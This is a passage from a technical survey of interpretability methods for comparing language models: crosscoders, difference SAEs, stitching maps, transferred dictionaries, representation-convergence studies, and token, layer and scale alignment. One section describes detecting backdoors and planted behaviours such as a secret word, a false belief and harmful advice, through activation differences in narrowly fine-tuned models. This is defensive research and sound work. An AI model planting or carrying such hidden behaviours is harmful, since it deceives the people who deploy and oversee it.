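A causal test supports this. The researchers added the contributions of selected latents to the base model's activation, ran the result through the remaining layers of the chat model, and measured how close the output probabilities came to the chat model's own. Adding all the latents closed 59% of the gap over whole responses and 78% over the first nine tokens scored, with little difference between the two crosscoders. So both crosscoders contained similar information, but decoder lengths showed which latents held it in only one of them, BatchTopK. Ranked by decoder length, the more chat-specific half of the 3,176 BatchTopK latents closed 50% of the gap on the early tokens, and the other half closed 6%. For L1, the half ranked as less chat-specific did slightly better than the other half. When the researchers ranked the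 L1 latents by latent scaling instead, the top half nearly matched the best BatchTopK latents.

The surviving latents are also easier to understand. One responds to false statements by the user, another to personal questions about the model, and others to different reasons for refusing a request. When the researchers amplified a latent for harmful requests and asked the chat model how to make cheese, it refused, citing complexity and safety. When they amplified a latent for stereotypes, it warned about harmful generalizations before discussing cheese. In the L1 crosscoder, the chat-only latents that scored worst on latent scaling were also the hardest to label, which probably explains some of the uninterpretable exclusive latents that Lindsey and colleagues reported.

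BatchTopK has its own bias towards shared latents, because it keeps the latents with the largest combined effect on both models. In an example from Minder and colleagues, a shared latent that lowers the loss by 0.6 in each model, or 1.2 in total, displaces an exclusive latent that lowers the loss by 1.0 in one model. Choosing the active latents for each model separately removes this preference. When they tried this, they found more chat-only latents but also more decoupling, and the number of latents that passed the test did not increase. The bias therefore seems to prevent some false exclusive latents as well as hide some real ones.

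Over whole responses, the BatchTopK crosscoder's reconstruction error contained slightly more of what distinguishes the chat model's behavior than its reconstruction did. The crosscoder also can't distinguish a concept that the chat model learned during fine-tuning from an old one that the model now uses in new places.

### Dictionaries built around the difference

To find what changed between two models, one could train a dictionary to describe only the change. A *difference SAE* is an ordinary SAE trained on one model's activation minus the other's. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) defines its input as $\Delta = x^{\text{fine-tuned}} - x^{\text{base}}$. Anything the two models represent identically cancels out before training, so it takes up no dictionary entries.

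The latent scaling team trained a difference SAE on the same Gemma pair and repeated their causal test. It closed 88% of the gap between the models' outputs, compared with about 60% for the crosscoder. Its error term accounted for only 30%, while the crosscoder's accounted for about 60%. A version with only 2,304 latents still closed 82%, so the advantage did not come from having more latents. The advantage is partly built in, because a difference SAE devotes its whole dictionary to the difference between the models, which is a small part of a crosscoder's task. Still, a difference SAE is probably the better first choice for finding out what fine-tuning changed.

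Training a dictionary on the difference between two models' activations loses the crosscoder's advantages for comparing different architectures. Subtraction requires the activations to have the same width and coordinates, and the resulting dictionary doesn't describe what the models share.

*Tied crosscoders* keep the shared dictionary and deal with decoupling directly. Each concept gets a group of three latents: a shared one, one for the base model and one for the chat model. The three have separate strengths but use the same pair of decoder vectors:

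$$\hat{x}^{\text{base}} = \sum_i (f_i^{\text{shared}} + f_i^{\text{base}})\, d_i^{\text{base}}, \qquad \hat{x}^{\text{chat}} = \sum_i (f_i^{\text{shared}} + f_i^{\text{chat}})\, d_i^{\text{chat}}$$

One model can use a concept when the other doesn't, and the dictionary can still treat it as the same concept. The loss favors using the shared latent whenever both models have the concept.

In one experiment, a researcher fine-tuned one copy of Gemma 2 2B to predict "blue" and "green" where they belonged, and another to swap them half the time. An ordinary crosscoder trained on both had one latent exclusive to each. Both latents promoted "blue" and "green", and their directions had a cosine similarity of 0.97 (1 would mean identical). The copies differed in when they predicted the colors, but the crosscoder represented this difference as two separate concepts.

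The tied crosscoder, trained on Gemma 2 2B and its chat version, connected chat behavior to features the base model already had. In two groups of latents, the chat latent was active when the assistant refused a request. The base latent was active on refusals in ordinary text in one group, and on legal and medical disclaimers in the other. How often a group's chat latent is active relative to its shared latent roughly measures how new the chat model's use is. But this evidence comes from reading examples, without a causal test. A tied crosscoder also has about twice as many parameters as an ordinary one with the same number of concepts. The equations would allow models of different widths, but the experiments didn't include any.

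Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, combine several of these ideas for *narrow fine-tuning*, where a model learns one specific behavior and its activations barely change. They use BatchTopK, designate 20% of the latents as shared, and add a term that makes the other latents, $U$, account for the difference between the models:

$$\mathcal{L}_\Delta = \Big\| \left(x^{\text{fine-tuned}} - x^{\text{base}}\right) - \sum_{i \in U} f_i \left(d_i^{\text{fine-tuned}} - d_i^{\text{base}}\right) \Big\|^2$$

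Each model also answers a set of general prompts, and both models then process all the answers. The effects of the fine-tuning appear more often in this text than in ordinary web pages.

They tested the method on ten models with planted behaviors, such as a false belief about baking temperatures, a secret word, or a tendency to give harmful advice. For each model, they took the three latents whose decoder lengths were most skewed towards the fine-tuned version and checked whether any of them could control the behavior. At least one could in all ten models. Using designated shared latents alone worked in six, and a BatchTopK crosscoder with up to 400 active latents per token worked in four.

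Despite that score, only the top-ranked of the three latents had a consistent effect in most cases, so a large difference in length between a latent's two decoder vectors was often misleading, even after the repairs. Exclusive latents also didn't always correspond to abilities that the base model lacked. The base model also endorsed the false temperature when Kassem and colleagues added the baking latent's direction to it.

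In a check for false alarms, the dictionary was trained on two identical copies of a Llama model, and every non-shared latent had a relative decoder norm between 0.492 and 0.506. This is an easy test because the copies don't differ at all. Using two copies fine-tuned on different harmless data would have been a harder test.

Delta-Crosscoder did worst on a model that had acquired a preference for cats from training on number sequences. Steering with the latent had only weak and inconsistent effects on unrelated prompts. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, had already shown that simple tools that don't require training a dictionary can reveal what a narrowly fine-tuned model learned. Delta-Crosscoder roughly matches the best published scores of that approach on three of the four kinds of planted behavior and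 scores lower on the cat preference.

### The same problem across layers

A similar question applies to crosscoders that cover several layers of one model, which Barez and colleagues describe as showing which features persist unchanged through a network and which ones later layers modify. Whether they show this depends on what it means for a latent to "use" a layer, and Demou and colleagues compare two definitions.

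*Norm coherence* is based on decoder lengths. It adds up a latent's decoder lengths over all layers and divides by the largest. *Functional coherence* does the same with a different quantity, the average share by which the latent's strength changes when the researchers set one layer's input to zero. For $L$ layers,

$$c^{\text{norm}}_i = \frac{\sum_\ell \|d_i^\ell\|}{\max_\ell \|d_i^\ell\|}, \qquad c^{\text{func}}_i = \frac{\sum_\ell s_i^\ell}{\max_\ell s_i^\ell}, \qquad s_i^\ell = \text{average of } \left|\frac{f_i - f_i^{\text{without } \ell}}{f_i}\right|$$

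Norm coherence and functional coherence both run from 1, when one layer accounts for everything, to $L$, when all layers count equally. A latent with a decoder length of 1 in one layer and 0.9 in seven others has a norm coherence of 7.3. If removing one layer's input changes the latent's strength by 80%, and removing any other layer's input changes it by 10%, its functional coherence is (0.8 + 0.7) / 0.8, or about 1.9. These values are close to Demou and colleagues' averages of above 7 and about 2.

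They conclude that standard crosscoders largely fail to find features that span layers, but this may go too far. A feature that one layer writes to the residual stream usually remains there in the following layers. The decoder must then write it into every layer's reconstruction, while the encoder can detect it by reading just one layer. Such a latent would have low functional coherence even though the feature is present throughout. Decoder lengths show only where the latent writes, so they measure something different from functional coherence.

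Other results show more clearly that something is wrong with the standard crosscoder. For each of six text-classification tasks, Demou and colleagues picked the single latent that best separated the classes. They scored it with F1, which combines the share of correct detections with the share of cases found. They also tested a redesigned dictionary, the *fmxcoder*, which builds every latent's weights from factors that all layers share. An optional masking step randomly hides some layers' inputs during training, so that latents can't depend on one layer. These are the average scores, in percent:

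| Model | Single-layer SAE | Standard crosscoder | fmxcoder | fmxcoder with masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 65.7 | 67.6 | 78.3 | 73.5 |
| Pythia-410M | 65.0 | 47.4 | 74.3 | 68.1 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 64.6 | 47.0 | 78.4 | 71.2 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 64.8 | 51.2 | 81.9 | 73.0 |

On three of the four models, the standard crosscoder did much worse than SAEs that each covered one layer. The fmxcoder did better than both. Its shared factors seem to account for most of the improvement, which did not come from latents using more layers. In Pythia-410M, where the researchers compared the variants, functional coherence stayed at about 2 without masking. Masking roughly doubled it but lowered the classification score, so high functional coherence is not a reliable sign of a useful dictionary. Each figure comes from a single training run.

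### Whether the fault lies in the loss

Defenders of crosscoders can reply that these are faults of particular losses and not of joint training. Minder and colleagues take this position, rejecting the L1 crosscoder's clean division into three groups as an artifact but recommending BatchTopK crosscoders, where they accept decoder lengths as a reasonable guide. In their BatchTopK dictionary, the decoder-length measure had correlations of 0.73 and 0.87 with the two latent-scaling ratios. Their experiment supports this reply well, because changing the sparsity rule removed most of the false exclusives while the models and the type of data stayed the same. The experiment also shows that a result about "crosscoders" may hold for only one loss. The crosscoder in *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, for example, has a penalty that doesn't include decoder lengths.

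But changes to the design can introduce new errors, including making exclusive features look shared. In *A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers* (2026), each crosscoder latent is a block of several numbers, which can describe curved features that a single direction would miss. On artificial data, this crosscoder often put a feature found only in model A and another found only in model B into the same block, which then looked shared because it wrote into both models. An ordinary latent prevents this because it has a single strength for both models. *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models* (2026) also reports too much apparent sharing, though with an ordinary crosscoder. Jiralerspong and Bricken avoid part of the problem by reserving some latents for each model from the start, but this can label a shared concept as exclusive.

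The evidence for the repairs is also narrower than the defenders' reply suggests, because most of it comes from comparing models with their own fine-tuned versions. Latent scaling, difference SAEs and the extra term in Delta-Crosscoder all require two models with the same coordinates, so they can't directly check a comparison between, say, Llama and Qwen. For any pair of models, researchers could remove one model's input and measure how much a latent's strength changes, but this would test only which inputs the encoder uses. To check whether a direction from one model exists in an unrelated one, they first need a map between the two activation spaces.

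## The case for separate dictionaries joined by a simple map

If two models arrange their features in much the same way, a single matrix may be enough to convert one model's activations into the other's. Researchers could then train an SAE on one model and apply it to the other, or train an SAE on each and match up the latents. Neither method uses a joint dictionary, so the models don't have to share a fixed number of latents. Researchers can also test directly whether a single matrix is enough, by fitting one and measuring its errors.

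### Fitting a map between two models

*Stitching* runs the first layers of one network, converts the activation with a small trained map, and lets the last layers of another network finish the computation. If the result is good and the map is too simple to do much computing of its own, the two networks probably encode information in similar ways. Chen and colleagues stitched pairs of language models from the same family, a smaller model A and a larger model B. They used two affine maps, each a matrix multiplication followed by a constant shift:

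$$T_\uparrow(x^A) = U x^A + u, \qquad T_\downarrow(x^B) = V x^B + v$$

Training minimizes

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathrm{MSE}\big(T_\uparrow(x^A), x^B\big) + \mathrm{MSE}\big(T_\downarrow(x^B), x^A\big) + \alpha\Big[\mathrm{MSE}\big(T_\downarrow(T_\uparrow(x^A)), x^A\big) + \mathrm{MSE}\big(T_\uparrow(T_\downarrow(x^B)), x^B\big)\Big]$$

where MSE is the mean squared error. The first two terms make each map predict the other model's activation. The bracket is an inversion penalty, which makes a round trip end near its starting point, and α is 1. Chen and colleagues fixed a layer in the smaller model and paired it with the layer of the larger model whose activations had the strongest linear correlation with it.

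The maps learn only to predict activations, so next-token prediction is an independent test. These are the average losses on web text, where lower is better:

| Pair | Small model | Large model | Small, then large | Large, then small |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 70M and 160M | 3.60 | 3.14 | 3.99 | 4.21 |
| GPT-2 Small and Medium | 3.07 | 2.77 | 3.08 | 3.35 |
| Gemma 2 2B and 9B | 2.52 | 2.36 | 3.28 | 2.73 |

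Chen and colleagues describe the stitched models as close to the originals, a description that fits GPT-2 best. In the Pythia and Gemma pairs, a stitched model that starts in the small model and finishes in the large one makes worse predictions than the small model alone.

In the Pythia pair, mapping the large model's own activation down and back up adds 0.15 to its loss, while substituting the small model's activation adds 0.85. The narrower space can therefore hold most of the information the large model uses, but the small model either doesn't compute all of it or represents it in a form that an affine map can't convert. The comparison somewhat favors the round trip, because the inversion penalty trains the maps for it.

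### Carrying a dictionary across

To use the small model's SAE on the large model, one can map the large model's activation down, apply the SAE, and map the reconstruction back up. Because both maps are affine, these three steps collapse into one new SAE. The strength of latent $i$ depends on

$$w_i \cdot (V x^B + v) + b_i = (V^\top w_i)\cdot x^B + (b_i + w_i \cdot v)$$

and the reconstruction becomes

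$$U\Big(c + \sum_i f_i\, d_i\Big) + u = (Uc + u) + \sum_i f_i\, (U d_i)$$

So the new latent has encoder vector $V^\top w_i$ and decoder vector $U d_i$, and the shifts only change the offsets.

Suppose A has two dimensions and B has three, $T_\downarrow$ turns $(p, q, r)$ into $(q, p/2)$, and $T_\uparrow$ turns $(s, t)$ into $(2t, s, 0)$. The SAE has two latents, one for each of A's coordinates. The activation (4, 1, 3) in B maps down to (1, 2), the latents have strengths 1 and 2, and the reconstruction maps back up to (4, 1, 0). The 3 is lost, and adding latents would not recover it. A transferred dictionary can read and write at most as many independent directions as the smaller model has dimensions. This limit is 512 of 768 in the Pythia pair and 2,304 of 3,584 in the Gemma pair.

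Chen and colleagues give this limit as a partial explanation for the modest quality of the transferred dictionaries before any further training:

| | Pythia | GPT-2 | Gemma 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance explained, original SAE in small model | 83% | 89% | 79% |
| Variance explained, transferred SAE in large model | 48% | 61% | 58% |
| Added loss, original SAE in small model | 0.36 | 0.08 | 0.50 |
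| Added loss, round trip without an SAE | 0.15 | 0.04 | 0.30 |
| Added loss, transferred SAE in large model | 2.16 | 0.96 | 0.85 |

In the Gemma pair, the added losses from the original SAE and the round trip sum to 0.80, close to the transferred SAE's 0.85. In the other two pairs, the sum is far below the transferred SAE's added loss. The missing dimensions can't explain this gap, because the round trip passes through the same narrow space. A more likely cause is that the mapped activations differ from those the SAE was trained on in ways that change which latents become active.

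A transferred dictionary is more useful as a starting point for training. In the Pythia pair, an SAE started from the transferred weights reached about 90% explained variance with 30% to 50% less computation than one started from random weights, including the computation to fit the map. Fitting the map took about $1.4 \times 10^{15}$ operations, roughly 1% of the $1.2 \times 10^{17}$ for a full SAE run on the larger model.

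That estimate leaves out the $8.2 \times 10^{16}$ operations used to train the small model's SAE, which is more than half the number needed to train the larger one. The method therefore saves computation only for someone who already has the small dictionary or wants both. The saving also shrinks as the dictionary gets smaller, and for small dictionaries the map takes more computation than it saves.

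### Which features transfer badly

A map can also transfer individual directions, including probes and steering vectors, from one model to another. Chen and colleagues trained probes on the smaller Pythia model for eight classification tasks and applied them unchanged to the larger model's mapped activations. Probes that used the whole activation were about as accurate as probes trained on the larger model itself. Probes that used only a few SAE latents did better than chance on most tasks, but they were poor at identifying programming languages and human languages until the researchers retrained them.

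For steering, they computed directions that make Gemma 2 answer English prompts in another language. A German direction mapped from the 9B model to the 2B model produced 79% of answers in German, against 81% with the 2B model's own direction. For Hungarian, the figures were 6% and 72%, and for Latvian, 0% and 50%. Directions for languages common in web text transferred better.

The problem here may be the map rather than the models. The map was trained on mostly English web text, so errors on Latvian barely affected its training loss. Rare features are at a disadvantage in a small crosscoder for much the same reason. This matters for model diffing, because an unexpected behavior is likely to be rare in ordinary text. Steering towards particular answer formats in chat models also transferred poorly, and Chen and colleagues suspect this is because the map was never trained on the markers that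 separate turns in a chat.

They also compared how well structural and semantic latents transferred. A language model rewrote sentences, keeping their structure but changing their content, for example by turning a list of fruit into a list of pets. Latents active on every version counted as structural and the rest as semantic. In GPT-2, structural latents transferred fairly consistently, while semantic ones tended to transfer either well or badly. This may be because larger models use their extra dimensions mainly for more specific meanings, but the sorting is rough and the transfer score is only a correlation.

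The two models in each pair tested share a developer, a tokenizer and most of their training data. The results show that a difference in size alone is not a major obstacle to a simple map, but they don't show whether one would work between Llama and Qwen. Where a good map exists, researchers can also use it to check a crosscoder's exclusive latents.

### Matching finished dictionaries

Latents in two trained SAEs can be matched without a map by running the same text through both models. Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, paired each latent in one dictionary with the latent in the other whose activity correlated with it most strongly. They required both models to use the same tokenizer so that they could compare activity token by token. They then discarded pairs that responded mainly to punctuation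 or blank space, pairs with no word in common among their five strongest tokens, and cases where several latents had the same partner.

For the remaining pairs, they tested whether latents close together in one dictionary have partners close together in the other. In the middle layers of several Pythia, Gemma and Llama pairs, the agreement was much higher than for random pairings. The filters had already removed pairs that looked unrelated, so this is evidence about how the matching latents are arranged, but it doesn't show how many latents match.

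The number of matching features is hard to interpret because SAEs are unstable. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two SAEs with 32,768 latents each on one layer of Pythia 160M. Both saw the same text in the same order and differed only in their random starting weights. They then found the one-to-one matching between the two SAEs' latents with the highest average cosine similarity, once for encoder vectors and once for decoder vectors. They called a latent shared if both matchings paired it with the same latent, with a similarity of at least 0.7 in both.

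Only 42% of the latents were shared. In dictionaries of 131,000 latents for Llama 3 8B, 30% were shared. With nine SAEs for the Pythia layer, about 35% of latents still appeared in just one. Many of these had clear meanings. For example, one latent responded to abbreviated names of places and institutions in legal citations, while its nearest counterpart in another run responded to punctuation.

A matching study of two models therefore needs a same-model baseline. Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind's public collection of SAEs for Gemma 2, doesn't provide a fair one, because DeepMind told Paulo and Belrose that all of its dictionaries started from the same random seed.

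Longer training increased the overlap between seeds, and larger dictionaries reduced it. SAEs with an L1 penalty overlapped more than TopK SAEs, but the L1 penalty also produced most of the false exclusive latents in the Gemma crosscoders.

Using a map to transfer one model's dictionary to the other avoids the mismatch, because both models then use the same list of latents. That list is not definitive, since Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE provides a useful way to divide up activations rather than an inventory of the features a model "truly" uses.

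### Whether models differ only by a rotation

An optimistic explanation for the mismatch between models is that they learn the same features but express them in rotated coordinates. McCann (2026) tested this in *Polymorphism Is Rotation* on nine copies of Pythia 70M initialized with different random weights. An SAE trained on one copy failed on the others, with an explained variance between −2.11 and 0.75 depending on the layer.

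McCann then looked for the rotation that best aligns the two sets of activations. With one row per token in each matrix, this is the *orthogonal Procrustes* problem:

$$R = \arg\min_{O^\top O = I} \|X^{B} O - X^{A}\|^2$$

A rotation preserves lengths and angles, so it is a stricter test than an affine map, which can also stretch and squash. After one rotation, fitted on a single batch of activations, the same SAE explained 85% to 99% of the variance in the other copies. The rotations looked like random draws from all possible rotations, as expected if each copy's coordinates are arbitrary.

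High explained variance is limited evidence that the rotation lines up individual features, because it may only restore the overall shape of the data. In a much smaller model that McCann also studied, random noise with the same mean and covariance as the real activations scored between 0.94 and 0.98, nearly as high as the rotated activations. A better test is whether each latent is active on the same tokens in both copies. In Pythia, the average correlation rose from almost zero before the rotation to between 0.25 and 0.44 after it. This is an improvement, but it leaves much of the latents' behavior unexplained.

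McCann also found that when separate SAEs learned from different copies, the best-matching decoder vectors had an average cosine similarity above 0.9 before any rotation. This is hard to reconcile with random rotations, because randomly rotated directions in 512 dimensions should match far less well. It could be because the SAEs started from the same random weights and stayed close to them, as may also happen in Gemma Scope.

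McCann, an independent researcher, tested no model with more than 71 million parameters. The copies he compared also had the same design and training data, so even a clear success would not extend to other model families. In a blog post, *Features of SAEs are universal*, he says the account would be false if a rotation failed to improve transfer between two models of about ten billion parameters, and he invites others to run that test.

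### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

The broadest argument for simple maps is the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024. It holds that as networks become more capable, their representations converge on a shared statistical model of reality, regardless of their architecture or whether they process text or images. As evidence, the researchers found that better language models have representations more similar to those of vision models.

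One of their measures, *mutual nearest neighbors*, finds the items closest to a given item in each model and computes the share that appears in both lists. If three of a caption's ten nearest captions describe images that are among the matching image's ten nearest, the score is 0.3. Other measures compare the pattern of similarities among all items.

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) showed that model size inflates such scores. The measures that compare whole patterns give even unrelated representations a positive score, which grows with width when the number of items is fixed. Researchers also usually report the best-matching pair of layers, and deeper models have more pairs to choose from. To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues repeatedly shuffled which image went with which caption and counted only similarity above what the shuffled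 data produced.

They applied this to 204 pairs of vision and language models, using 1,024 captioned images. The correlation between similarity and the language model's ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45 for a standard whole-pattern measure, but stayed near 0.85 for mutual nearest neighbors. They concluded that models converge on which items are close together, but not on the distances between them.

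In *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, You, Jang and colleagues (2026) accept the point about distances but dispute that the agreement is only local. They connected all the items in each model with the shortest possible network of links and counted the links that two models had in common. This measure covers the whole dataset without requiring equal distances, and it also rose with model ability after the same correction. When they also required the distances to agree, similarity fell and the trend flattened.

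Even agreement about neighbors may depend on how many items are compared. *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026) gives examples from a collection of 15 million captioned images. In these examples, as the collection grows, the nearest neighbor in a vision model and the nearest neighbor in a language model both become closer matches, but they are no longer the same item. A test with about a thousand items could miss this.

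These studies compare language models with vision or video models. Two language models trained on similar text should be easier to align, but the results still help predict what kind of map to expect. If distances between representations differ across two models, no rotation can align them exactly, though an affine map might. Even when the nearest neighbors match, a good affine map may not exist, because a curved distortion can preserve neighbors. Fitting a map and testing it gives better evidence that an SAE will transfer than any similarity score.

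Concepts also tend to align better between closely related models. *Beyond Linear Concepts* (2026) reports concept alignment above 0.8 between successive training stages of one model, higher than is typical between different models. Good results between versions of one model are therefore weak evidence that a method will work across model families.

### Attaching new models to a fixed space

Separate maps for every pair of models become hard to manage as the number of models grows. Translating directly between five models in every direction takes 20 maps, while connecting each model to a common space takes only ten, two per model. In *One Adapter Pair per Model*, Kim, Mun and Han (2026) built a 3,072-dimensional common space for four models from different families (Llama 3.2, Qwen3, SmolLM2 and Falcon3). Each model has one linear map into the space and another out of it, and all the models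 share two small nonlinear networks. The maps are trained to reconstruct each model's activations, to translate between models, and to place the same text at the same point whichever model processes it.

Kim and colleagues then froze everything and attached a fifth model, OLMo-2-7B, by fitting only that model's two maps. About 10,000 matched positions in text were enough for nearly perfect retrieval of the same passage across models. Probes trained on the first four models worked almost as well on OLMo, scoring an average of 0.959 against 0.966 (1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance).

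They also trained a single SAE in the shared space, with 32 latents active at a time. For any two of the five models given the same text, the latents active for both averaged about 60% of those active for either, which corresponds to sharing about 24 of the 32. The overlap was as high for OLMo as for the others, although the SAE was not trained on its activations.

This is much stronger evidence for simple maps across families than the same-family stitches, but Kim and colleagues chose their models for compatibility. They first fitted a linear map from each candidate to Llama and tested whether it could pick out the matching passage from among 4,096 passages. Candidates succeeded either at least 90% of the time or at most 5% of the time, and the study included only the successful ones. So a linear map seems to work very well for some models and hardly at all for others. The limit on dimensions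 also applies here, since OLMo's activations have 4,096 dimensions, more than the shared space. When the researchers held out OLMo, its maps preserved only 73% of the variance, compared with about 97% when they held out any of the other models.

Puri, Berend and colleagues (2025), in *Atlas-Alignment*, map new models to a labeled dictionary instead of an unlabeled space. Their *concept atlas* is a Gemma Scope SAE for Gemma 2 2B whose latents already have descriptions. They ran the same 500,000 passages through Gemma and a new model, kept only the highest value of each latent or neuron in each passage, and fitted a rotation between the two sets of values. Because they keep one value per passage, the models' tokenizers don't have to match, but the method discards where in the passage a concept occurs.

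In one test, they wrote passages for the concept behind each of 454 Llama neurons, looked up those passages in the atlas, and used a rotation to map the results back to Llama. The rotation nearly always ranked the right neuron first. Ordinary linear regression, which is less constrained, almost never did, and it got worse with more training data. Steering with atlas concepts also worked. The effect was modest in GPT-2 and a small Qwen model, and strong in Llama when they steered several layers at once.

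A harder test used only the mapped direction to rank passages by how strongly they express a concept. The rotation's average precision was between 0.36 and 0.49 across GPT-2, Qwen, Ministral and Llama, compared with 0.046 for chance and 1 for a perfect ranking. The map therefore preserves the general meaning of a concept between model families but loses much of the detail. On a Gemma model held out of training, Ognev and colleagues got better results by training a new encoder and decoder for a frozen dictionary than by using an atlas-style linear map.

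An atlas also has no entry for a concept that its original dictionary lacks. It can help researchers find familiar concepts in a new model with little compute, but a concept that only the new model has will either go unnoticed or show up as a mixture of existing entries.

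## Where a model's design enters the procedure

Crosscoders, stitching maps and concept atlases all start from pairs of vectors, one from each model, for the same piece of text. To make these pairs, researchers have to decide which tokens correspond, which layers correspond and how to scale the vectors, and each decision depends on how the models are built.

### Matching tokens

If two models use the same tokenizer, pairing their tokens is easy, because the tenth token of a text is the same for both. Different tokenizers can split the same text differently. In an example from Jiralerspong and Bricken, one tokenizer keeps "1989" whole and the other splits it into "198" and "9". If tokens were paired by position, every later pair would be off by one.

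Their algorithm compares text instead of positions. It moves through both token lists from left to right, skipping special tokens, such as those that separate turns in a chat, and tokens that contain only white space. At the year, it first compares "1989" with "198", which don't match. It then adds the next token to whichever side has the shorter text, so the second side becomes "198" plus "9" and the texts match. The algorithm keeps the activation of the last token on each side, "1989" for the first model and "9" for the second, and discards the activation for "198". It continues with the next word. If it can't find a match, it keeps the pairs it has made so far and drops the rest of the text.

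Jiralerspong and Bricken tested this on 1,000 texts for each of two pairs of models. The algorithm aligned 992 texts to the end for Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, and 991 for OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B and DeepSeek's version of Qwen3-8B. Of the 17 failures, 14 were chats and 14 contained unusual characters, most often curly quotation marks. Others involved emoji, Korean text or line-drawing characters.

Ognev and colleagues extended the algorithm to four tokenizers at once, so all four windows have to end at the same place in the text. In 93% of cases, each window was a single token. Only 9 of 11,504 passages failed, but the passages came from English educational web pages, which are easier to align than chats. All nine failures hit the limit of 16 tokens per window. Seven involved Khmer, Lao or Hebrew writing, where some tokenizers split a single character into fragments that aren't readable on their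 own. The other two were 17-digit numbers, which can't fit because Qwen3 and Gemma-3 give every digit its own token.

Jiralerspong and Bricken argue that these failures do little harm, since a feature that occurs in a failed text will usually occur in many others. This is convincing for common features, but less so for a feature specific to a language such as Khmer, because the failures are concentrated in the text where it would appear.

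Successful matches also lose information. In the four-tokenizer version, between 5% and 7% of the tokens inside windows are not the last in their window, so their activations are discarded. Jiralerspong and Bricken hope that attention has gathered the meaning of the whole window into the last token. That is plausible for "1989", since both models have read the same text by that point. But the losses fall mainly on long numbers, rare names and unusual scripts, and a feature that is active only in the middle of a word would be lost. The last tokens may also not be fully comparable. A model that has just read "9" may represent that it is finishing a split number, and this could appear in a crosscoder as a feature exclusive to that model when it reflects only the tokenizer.

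The skipped tokens may matter more. Because white space and special tokens are skipped, the dictionary gets no examples of code indentation as a separate token or of the markers between turns in a chat. Chen and colleagues suspected that the missing markers hurt transfer between chat models.

A cruder solution is not to match tokens at all. *A Unified Model for Cross-Domain Clone Detection via Model Merging* (2026) averages each model's activations over a whole sample of code and fits a linear map between the averages. This works with any pair of tokenizers, but a feature that is active on one token in 100 contributes only a hundredth of its strength to the average. The window method keeps much more detail. It also allows a new model to be added without changing the older models' data, because Ognev and colleagues store where each window ends in the text and the new model's tokens can be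 fitted to those windows.

### Matching layers

Layer 16 may be halfway through one model and a fifth of the way through another, so researchers usually choose layers by relative depth. Jiralerspong and Bricken used the middle layer of each model, which for their second pair meant layer 12 of GPT-OSS-20B and layer 16 of the DeepSeek model. Ognev and colleagues used layers about 85% of the way through.

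Good evidence supports relative depth as a first guess for matching layers across models. Wolfram and Schein (2025), in *Layers at Similar Depths Generate Similar Activations Across LLM Architectures*, compared every layer of 24 open models, from one billion to 70 billion parameters, with every layer of the others. They ran 2,048 web texts through each model and compared layers by mutual nearest neighbors, the overlap between each text's ten nearest neighbors in the two layers. For every pair of models, layers at similar relative depths shared more neighbors than other layers did.

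In one of their examples, a text about ice climbing, layer 10 of Llama-3.1-8B and layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B shared seven of the text's ten nearest neighbors, while layers 10 and 30 of the Llama model shared none. Two layers of one model can therefore differ more than two layers of different models. The example also shows that relative depth is only a rough guide to which layers match, because the matching layers are 31% of the way through Llama's 32 layers and 48% of the way through Gemma's 42.

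Matching layers by relative depth is less reliable when models differ greatly in size. Wolfram and Schein compared Llama-3.1-70B, which has 80 layers, with Mistral-7B, which has 32. The early layers corresponded almost one to one, while many middle layers of Llama resembled a few in Mistral. Matching by relative depth would pair Mistral's layer 10 with Llama's layer 25, whereas the one-to-one pattern would pair it with Llama's layer 10.

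Researchers can instead measure the similarity between layers and pick the best match, as Chen and colleagues did with linear correlation. The match then depends on the text they use. Wolfram and Schein found that Gemma-2-9B and its instruction-tuned version matched at all depths on web text, but that the later layers were much less similar on prompts that tested instruction-following. A layer chosen on web text may therefore match poorly on the chats where an auditor expects to find differences.

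A small mismatch between layers probably does little harm to most features. When Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder on all the layers of one model, most latents were strongest at one layer and faded on either side, often gradually. But if one model forms a feature just before the chosen layer and the other forms it just after, the feature will look exclusive to the first model even though both have it.

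The choice of layer also affects how much the models appear to share. Ognev and colleagues measured how well a dictionary could reconstruct one model's activations from another model's latents. In an early version of their experiment, the average FVE was 0.602 at 85% depth and 0.652 at middle depth. They chose one depth without tuning it, so a different choice might change their other results too.

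Lindsey and colleagues suggested including several layers from each model. This avoids choosing a single pair of layers, but it makes the dictionary larger and its latents harder to interpret. Demou and colleagues found that most latents in such a crosscoder depend on only a couple of layers. They attribute this partly to the loss, which adds up the errors layer by layer. Nothing ties a latent's weights at one layer to its weights at another. Lindsey and colleagues also tried limiting each latent to a few neighboring layers. The results changed steadily with the number of layers allowed, and no number stood out as the best compromise. With two models, this would also require knowing in advance which layers are neighbors across the models.

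### Matching scale

Squared error depends on the scale of the activations. If activations have a typical length of 20 in model A and 2,000 in model B, a 1% error in model B's activation adds 20² = 400 to the loss, as much as ignoring model A's activation. Such differences occur in practice, as the typical activation lengths of Ognev and colleagues' four models span three orders of magnitude.

Jiralerspong and Bricken therefore rescale both models' activations so that the median length is

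$$\sqrt{\frac{d_A + d_B}{2}}$$

where $d_A$ and $d_B$ are the models' widths. GPT-OSS-20B has 2,880 dimensions and the DeepSeek model has 4,096, so the median length for that pair is about 59.

Rescaling corrects the typical length of activations but leaves outliers. In Qwen, some activations were up to ten times as long as the median, especially at the first token of a text. An activation that long can add as much to the squared error as 100 ordinary ones, so the dictionary could use many latents to represent first tokens. Jiralerspong and Bricken excluded from the loss any activation more than twice as long as its batch's median. This makes training more stable, but the dictionary then doesn't have to represent the information in those activations, so the comparison may miss differences in how two models treat the first token.

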